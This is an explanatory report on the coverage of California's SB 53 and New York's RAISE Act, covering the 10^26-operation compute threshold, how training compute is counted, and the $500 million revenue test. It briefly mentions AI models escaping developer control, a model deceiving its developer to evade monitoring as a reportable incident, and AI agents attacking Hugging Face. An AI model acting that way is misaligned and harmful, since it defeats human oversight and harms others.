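# Which AI developers beyond the leading labs are covered by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

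## What the two laws require, and of whom

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies that train the AI models requiring the most computation, defined as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Neither law names specific companies. Both require the companies they cover to publish basic facts about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe.

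Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes it as a pared-down version of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed. SB 53 draws on the recommendations of a group of experts whom Newsom convened after the veto and who reported in June 2025. A committee of the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

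New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and she signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Most of the new wording follows California's, so anything written about the RAISE Act in 2025 describes a rather different law.

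New York splits enforcement between the Attorney General, who can sue for the large penalties, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, which registers developers, receives their reports and can impose smaller daily fines itself. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the oversight office's first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

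### The two-step test

The first condition is that the developer has a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which both laws call a frontier model.

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model uses an enormous number of operations to adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. A chip that carried out 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26, and ten thousand such chips working together would need just under four months.

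California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) both define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The models behind general chatbots easily meet this definition. A model trained only on weather records to produce only forecasts probably would not, however much computation went into it.

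Developers usually train in stages. Pre-training is the first large run, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Post-training follows, and can include fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Both laws add together the computing power used in these stages, though some details of the calculation are open to dispute.

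Neither law exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Both define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which seems to describe an open-weight release.

The definition of a frontier developer depends on training a model rather than releasing it. It covers any person who has trained a frontier model or begun training one, provided they have used or intend to use the threshold amount of computation. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a long training run, months before it has a product and possibly without ever offering one.

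The second step is a revenue test that applies only to a developer that has passed the first. The developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The text does not limit this to revenue from AI.

That leaves three possible results:

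- **Not covered.** A retail group with $50 billion in sales trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. It owes nothing under either law.
- **Smaller frontier developer.** A start-up with $40 million in revenue begins a run that it plans to take to 2 × 10^26. It owes the lighter duties. (The statutes have no name for this group.)
- **Large frontier developer.** The same retail group decides to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It owes everything.

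The retail group skips the middle category, because any company that already earns more than $500 million can go from having no duties to having all of them with a single training run.

### What each group must do

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy, copyright or lost jobs.

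| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large only | Publish it, comply with it and review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same, but the framework must go into detail |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | Publish by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed | Same |
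| Transparency report: risk assessments | Large only | Add summaries of the assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Report to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred |
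| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Send every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Send every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| No materially false or misleading statements | All, about catastrophic risk; large, also about following the framework | Yes, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same |
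| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | No gagging of, or retaliation against, safety staff who report dangers or violations; notice of their rights | None |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | Yes, with monthly updates to the person who reported | None |
| Registration and fees | Large only | None | File a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of DIGIT's costs |
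| Maximum penalties | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; also $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees |

The most demanding requirement is the framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The statutes leave the developer to set the danger level and choose the safeguards, but breaking its own framework is a violation that can bring a penalty. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. New York may have changed the wording because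 a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. The ten subjects match, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, treats the required frameworks as identical, but a thin document written for California could still fall short in New York.

Smaller frontier developers face lighter requirements. Their transparency reports must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies publish nearly all of this anyway, and both laws allow it to appear in a longer document such as a model card, the technical description that often accompanies a release. A developer that never deploys its model does not have to publish a transparency report, and giving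 a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

Both groups must report incidents, and the two states differ most on this requirement. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows three days, and that period can start sooner because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. In practice, a developer active in both states will have to meet New York's deadline.

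A developer may rarely have to report anything, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also qualifies, and that can be more than $1 billion of property damage with nobody hurt. The only incident that qualifies without actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

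Of the two laws, only SB 53 has whistleblower rules. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rest of SB 53 is about frontier models, but these rules define the danger by reference to any foundation model, so safety staff at a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller models. These employees can sue over retaliation, and a judge can award them lawyers' fees, whichever side of the $500 million line their employer is on.

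The civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) also rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the RAISE Act. New York's registration duty likewise applies only to developers above the revenue threshold for that category. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming itself, its offices and its main owners. DIGIT must publish a list of those who file.

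A state can still sue a company that neither law covers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which have no compute or revenue threshold. A company outside both laws does avoid the routine duties of publishing a framework, summarising its risk assessments and reporting incidents on a deadline.

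### Why coverage matters most outside the three leading labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train models at the largest scale and belong to groups with revenue far above $500 million, so there is seldom doubt that the laws cover them. The laws also change less for them than one might expect. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frontier AI frameworks, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. A company that doesn't already publish risk assessments may do so only if the laws cover it.

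The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it accepted that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation. The thresholds are its compromise for now. A rich technology company easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether it is covered depends on how much computation went into its best model, a figure it may never have published. For a start-up with a very large training run, the open question is more likely to be revenue.

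Neither law has a procedure for the state to declare a developer covered. Each company must determine for itself whether it is covered, starting with the count of computing operations.

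## How training compute is counted towards 10^26 operations

The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than either law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, and SB 1047 used it again in 2024. President Trump revoked the order and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but SB 53 kept the number, and the RAISE Act took it from SB 53. The threshold is a total number of operations, which engineers write as 10^26 FLOP, for floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), mixes up the two when it describes SB 1047.

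### The two definitions

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on floating-point ones. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Legislature copied these definitions almost word for word, so nearly any argument about how to interpret them in one law also applies to the other.

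Coverage begins on the first day of a training run because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, provided that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company halfway through a run is therefore covered if it intends to pass 10^26 operations, even though it has not yet done so.

A plan to train a frontier model does not bring a company under the definition, even if it has the data centre to carry the plan out, because the company has not initiated any training until the run begins. The Assembly committee's analysis paraphrases the definition more broadly, as covering anyone who "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute. A company that starts such a run and gives up at 4 × 10^25 operations probably stops being covered, since it has not used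 the threshold amount and no longer intends to. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, states that once a developer qualifies for a model, it stays bound for that model even if its later use of compute falls below the threshold, but the definitions contain no such rule.

Hosting or selling another company's model is not training it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) excludes companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models from the definition of a frontier developer. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a cloud company that only rents out the chips on which a customer trains a model is not training it either. If the two companies built the model together, they might count as one person under New York's law, because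 its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions does not include "person".

### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody counts the operations one at a time. Developers usually estimate them from the size of the model and the amount of text:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the same standard figures of 2 operations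 per parameter for each token a model reads or writes and 6 for each token it trains on.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is just under the threshold. The same model would cross it if trained on about 41.7 trillion tokens, or if post-training added 4 × 10^24 operations. Repeated text counts each time, so two passes through a collection of 20 trillion tokens count as 40 trillion.

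The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, to process each token. The laws count operations, and the other experts perform none for that token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token. Training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Someone who put all 1 trillion parameters into the formula would get 2.4 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the developer was covered. The announcement of a "trillion-parameter model" is therefore weak evidence that its developer is covered.

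The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips reach only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because they lose time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take about 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

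For that reason, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, prefers to count operations from the model's design and data when it has the details. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also calls the design-based formula more precise, but it accepts both methods and suggests that a firm might use the hardware method for a first screening.

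The Forum would also accept approximations, such as ignoring the routers' arithmetic, as long as together they change the total by less than 5%. That is harmless for most models, but an error of nearly 5% would be enough to hide that the 400-billion-parameter model above had crossed 10^26 operations. Neither law's definitions specify a counting method or a margin of error.

### Which operations belong in the total

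The Forum's brief proposes rules for several items that the statutes leave open. It dates from 2024, before either law, and neither law adopts it. Its exclusions lower the compute totals of the Forum's own members, which is a reason to check each exclusion against the statutory text.

Both laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, in which a model writes practice attempts, known as rollouts, and then trains on them. Only the training changes the model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 4 trillion tokens of rollouts and its developer trains it on the best 1 trillion. Writing the rollouts takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations, and the training takes 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 9.84 × 10^25 without the writing and 1.016 × 10^26 with it, so counting the rollouts puts the developer over the threshold. The stronger argument is for counting them, because reinforcement learning cannot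 take place without attempts to score. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts both the writing and the training in its experiments.

This question is becoming more important. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with staff of Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the European Union's AI Act. By 2025, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The article adds that developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts, and that existing rules miss this compute altogether. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that the reward model is a different model with its own total. The state could reply that its compute counts towards the main model because the developer built it for that model's reinforcement learning.

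The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it counts. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts this compute and that Biden's order did not. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The wording slightly favours excluding this compute, since the developer generates the text before the "original training run" begins and doing so changes no parameter of the new model. But the clause lists what the total "shall include", and such a list may not be exhaustive. The same uncertainty applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

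Counting failed runs and experiments would greatly increase a developer's total. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs were a small share of spending on research compute at all three. A developer could therefore use far more than 10^26 operations in a year without putting that much into any one model. Such a developer is almost certainly not covered, because both laws count operations per foundation model, not per year. The Forum also excludes versions that a developer discards. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts because it went into the final model. By the Forum's reasoning, compute used between the last save and the crash does not count, because it contributed nothing to the model.

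The Forum's exclusion of recomputation is more doubtful. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Forum would ignore the repeated work because it doesn't make the model more capable. But the chips still perform these operations to train the model, and neither definition exempts operations that add no capability, so a developer that excludes them is relying more on industry practice than on the statutes. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the factor in the formula from 6 to 8, which would take the 400-billion-parameter model from 9.6 × 10^25 operations to 1.28 × 10^26, above the threshold.

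Low-precision arithmetic is the easiest item to count because both laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", with no discount for small ones. The Forum also counts every operation the same. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so they reach the threshold sooner. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips above would pass 10^26 in about 15 days using 8-bit numbers.

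If a developer joins two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations and then trains the result as a whole, the Forum would count all the training, for a total of more than 1.2 × 10^26. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter remain two models with separate totals, because nobody has trained them together. The Forum's rule leaves unclear how to count compute when a developer averages the parameters of two models and does no further training. The nearest phrase in the statutes, "other material modifications", could cover such a merger, although it refers to a single preceding model.

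A model's total includes the compute used to train the earlier versions it was built from. Suppose a company pre-trains version 1 with 8 × 10^25 operations, updates it to version 2 with another 1.5 × 10^25, and updates that to version 3 with 10^25 more. Version 3 has a total of 1.05 × 10^26, even though no single step reached 10^26. The company becomes a frontier developer when it begins the last update, if it intends to finish it. The clause has no time limit, so the updates could be years apart. However, if two variants branch off from the same base, the operations used to update one do not count towards the other, and the count for a model trained from scratch starts at zero. The Forum suggested that a developer with several variants above a threshold should report only on the best one in each six-month period, but neither law allows this.

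### Further training of another company's model

The hardest case is a company that further trains another company's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and another fine-tunes that model with 10^23 operations, a three-thousandth of the original amount. The first company is clearly a frontier developer. Whether the second is also one depends on how two clauses are read together.

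One possibility is a cumulative reading, which adds the compute from fine-tuning to the compute from the original run. The clause on stages includes the original run in the total, and it refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer made that model. The fine-tuned version would therefore have a total of slightly more than 3 × 10^26 operations and be a frontier model, and the company that fine-tuned it would have trained it. The company would also meet the requirement that the person has used enough compute, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications of a frontier model, which include the original run.

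The alternative is to count only the compute that the modifying company used. The definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person" has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount, and the company in the example used 10^23 operations. On this reading, the clause on stages only stops a developer from treating its own pre-training and post-training as separate projects that each stay below the threshold.

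The two readings give different answers in the cases that are likely to be common:

| Original model, made by another company | Compute the modifying company adds | Covered if only its own compute counts? | Covered if the original run counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

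Both readings have awkward results. Under the own-compute reading, the model in the second row has no frontier developer, even though it took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because neither company exceeded the threshold on its own. In the first row, the cumulative reading would make a frontier developer of a student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model on a rented machine over a weekend. The student would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. A bank with revenue above $500 million that did the same for its own customer service would also need a frontier AI framework.

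Published commentary does not settle whether a developer that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute from the original training run. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's last weeks in the legislature, argues that the person who trained the model, and "not someone else", must have used the 10^26 operations, and that a large company can avoid the heavier duties by licensing a base model and customising it. A reader replied by quoting the clause on stages and asking why the original run would not count for someone who fine-tunes. The post did not answer that question.

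Law firms and policy groups mostly restate the clause. Davis Polk, writing about New York's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe the total as original training plus later modifications, without discussing whose compute it is. Nelson Mullins comes closer to the cumulative reading. It advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate each one's cumulative compute. Davis Wright Tremaine instead tells organisations that use frontier models to ask whether their own training exceeds the threshold or is meant to.

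The reading that counts only the compute a developer itself used seems the stronger of the two. If the original run always counted, the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet that condition automatically, and courts are reluctant to treat words in a statute as redundant. The legislative record also supports this reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as developers that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and explained the condition as access to enough compute to reach the threshold, which someone with a rented machine does not have.

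The legislature had already written a rule for this case in SB 1047. Under the California State Assembly's summary of that bill, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. For the federal order, the paper suggests counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. It chose that level because the gain in performance became statistically significant, at about 2%, when fine-tuning reached 14.4%. SB 53 has neither a fixed nor a percentage cut-off for fine-tuning. The legislature may have decided to leave fine-tuners alone, or it may have meant the clause on stages to replace the old rule. The committee's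 analysis does not show which.

Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a model. *More on SB 53* complained that the bill did not say who had to have modified it. If a stranger alters an open-weight model, the original developer may never find out. This worry seems overstated, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and the original developer has not deployed the stranger's version. Still, the definitions do not include the sentence the post asked for, which would have excluded changes by unaffiliated third parties.

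A cautious company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold could publish the short transparency report. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, complying with the cumulative reading would cost much more, so it has more reason to ask the regulator whether that reading applies. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, whereas California gave no agency a comparably broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

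### Why lawmakers used compute, and the case against it

After his veto, Newsom convened experts whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes four things a threshold could measure: a property of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of making the model, including compute; the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities; or the model's impact, such as the number of people who use it.

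Compute has the advantage of being known early, which matters for laws that impose duties during training. A developer budgets for compute before training begins, while test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Methods for measuring compute are also fairly well established, whereas experts still disagree about which safety tests to trust. The companies that run data centres could in principle check a developer's figure.

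That last advantage is mostly theoretical under these two laws, because each developer works out its own status. Bommasani and colleagues warn about such arrangements, noting that an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide alone whether it applied to them led to "widespread null compliance".

The most basic objection is that compute does not measure danger. In his veto of SB 1047, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, and that a law aimed only at large models could give the public a false sense of security. The expert report adds that compute is a weak predictor of risk because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. Compute also varies between kinds of model, so a threshold suited to text may be wrong for images or video.

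Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede this and argue for a narrower use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through testing, and that the test results should inform which safeguards a developer needs. Epoch AI similarly argues that the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing in the models that use the most compute, so a threshold can identify which models to examine even if it can't predict what they will do. Much therefore depends on what the law requires of a developer that crosses the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, which fits this narrower use fairly well.

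A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so equally capable models fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more developers cross it. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of about 20 models above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26. The expert report recommended that lawmakers be able to change both the threshold and what it measures. California's law provides for yearly recommendations to the legislature on such changes, due to begin by January 2027.

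The most serious technical objection is that developers can now make a model more capable without much more training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but combined with longer reasoning on each question, it raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48% to 77%. Longer reasoning uses inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, as does generating many answers and keeping the best. None of this inference compute counts towards 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. By that estimate, a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, as Ansari (2026) says in *Beyond Training*.

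These estimates need some caution. Pistillo and Villalobos derived them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and they say that extra inference can replace training compute only within limits. The extra inference also costs money every time the model runs, which makes the approach expensive for a product with millions of users. The cost may be much less of a barrier for one determined attacker with one problem to solve, which is closer to the kind of catastrophe the laws address. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, but not sufficient on their own.

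Bommasani and colleagues similarly advised against using compute alone and thought that it might work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. When they published a draft for comment, every respondent who discussed compute thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws, though some called them necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

The legislatures followed this advice only in part. They added a second threshold based on revenue, which indicates whether a company can afford the heavier duties, not whether its model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations and also lets the regulator consider other evidence about a model, including test results, the size of its dataset and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't take such evidence into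 account. The laws therefore require some disclosure from the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 operations but don't cover a model below that threshold, even if tests show that it is dangerous.

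## How revenue separates large from smaller frontier developers

Under both laws, a developer that passes 10^26 operations owes the heavier duties only if the "annual gross revenues" of the developer and its affiliates "collectively" exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Legislature's amending bill and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, define this revenue test in the same words.

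### What counts as revenue

Neither law defines gross revenue. In ordinary accounting it means income from sales before subtracting costs, so a lab that sells $600 million of AI services is large even if it loses $5 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so a lab that raises $5 billion but sells only $20 million of services is a smaller developer.

The definition covers revenue from any business in any country. If a Japanese carmaker sets up a subsidiary to train a frontier model, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer from the first day of training, even if it has never sold anything, because the parent's car sales count.

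Accounting could determine whether a developer near the revenue threshold counts as large. Many developers sell access to their models through a cloud company that keeps part of the price. Suppose customers pay $600 million in a year and the cloud company keeps $150 million. Under US accounting rules, the developer records the full $600 million if it controls the service before the customer receives it. If the cloud company controls the service, the developer records only the $450 million it is paid and stays below the threshold. The statutes don't specify whether the developer's own accounts determine which side of the threshold it falls on.

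Sales within a group raise a similar problem. If a lab sells $300 million of services to its parent, and the parent sells $300 million of goods to outsiders, adding up each company's revenue gives $600 million. Consolidated accounts leave out the internal sale and give $300 million. The word "collectively" fits the consolidated figure better, since the group took in only $300 million from outsiders.

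### When an investor is an affiliate

Whether an investor is an affiliate depends on "control", which neither law defines. A court would probably start with the definition in California's Corporations Code, which defines "affiliate" in almost the same words and, in section 160, generally describes control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. A majority of the voting shares normally gives an investor that power, but a large minority stake normally doesn't, because the other shareholders can outvote it.

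Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024 and described itself as a minority investor. On these facts, neither investor could direct the lab's management, so neither would be an affiliate of the lab it invested in. These holdings change as the labs raise more money.

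Affiliation makes no practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, since each has more than $500 million in revenue on its own. It also wouldn't make Microsoft or Amazon a frontier developer. The definitions combine affiliates' revenue but don't provide for combining their compute, so each company must still have trained a frontier model itself, unless New York treats companies that train one jointly as a single person.

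Minority stakes matter much more for a start-up with $40 million in revenue. If a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of it, the start-up is probably still a smaller developer, but it becomes a large one if the cloud company buys 51% of the votes. Between those levels, contracts matter as well as shares. Investors commonly have a veto over a sale of the company, which doesn't amount to running it. The right to choose most of the board probably does amount to running the company, even for an investor with 30% of the shares.

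The controlling party can also be a person. A founder who holds 15% of a lab's shares but 55% of its votes controls the lab. If the same founder controls a logistics company with $3 billion in revenue, the two companies are under common control and the lab is a large frontier developer.

New York may end up with a stricter test of control than California. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, used a very similar definition of "affiliate" in its rules for virtual-currency businesses. The state's Insurance Law, which the same department enforces, presumes control once an investor holds 10% of the voting shares, unless the investor shows otherwise. The RAISE Act has no such presumption. If DIGIT adopted one by rule, many start-ups with a big technology company among their investors would have to show that that company doesn't control them.

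The act gives some reason to doubt such a low figure. When it registers, a privately held large developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, according to the New York State Senate's text. The legislature could have set a percentage of ownership for affiliates too, but it defined them by control instead.

### Why the calendar year matters

Start-ups often advertise a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but it doesn't count under either law. Suppose a start-up takes in $6 million in January 2026 and adds $4 million to its monthly revenue every month, reaching $50 million in December. Its run rate is then $600 million, but its revenue for 2026 is $336 million, so it remains a smaller developer throughout 2027, however fast it grows that year. If it keeps earning $50 million a month, its 2027 revenue will be $600 million and it will become a large developer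 on 1 January 2028.

The two laws' different starting dates add another wrinkle. This is how a frontier developer's status would change if it had $400 million in revenue in 2025, $700 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027:

| Year of the duties | Revenue that counts | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $400 million, from 2025 | Smaller | Not yet in force |
| 2027 | $700 million, from 2026 | Large | Large |
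| 2028 | $450 million, from 2027 | Smaller | Smaller |

The New York law takes effect in 2027 but uses 2026 revenue, so a developer that passes $500 million in 2026 gets no first year of lighter requirements there. Neither law's definition gives a newly large developer a grace period. The developer needs a framework on 1 January, possibly weeks before its accountants have finalized the previous year's revenue, and in New York it also needs a disclosure statement on file. A developer that expects to finish the year near $500 million therefore has to prepare before it knows whether it counts as large.

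An acquisition could change a developer's status faster. Suppose a group that earned more than $500 million last year buys a start-up in March. Under the most natural reading of the definition, the start-up becomes a large developer as soon as the purchase closes. One could also read the definition as counting only companies that were affiliates during the previous year, which would delay the change until the following January, but there is no obvious reason to give the start-up lighter duties until then.

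### How the line moved to $500 million

The early version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. In July 2025, amendments added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amendments of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Its analysis gives no reason for choosing $500 million.

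The September amendments also created the two tiers, which reduced duties for some frontier developers and added them for others. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue moved from the heavier duties to the lighter ones. One with $50 million, which had fallen outside the definition of a large developer, now had to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 focused on "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development", according to the Senate floor analysis. The bill's sponsors wrote that it would "impose no burden on smaller companies". Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't face unnecessary regulatory burdens.

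Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the governor's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company. The experts wrote that such thresholds might miss small developers of risky models while catching big companies in other industries that were only exploring AI.

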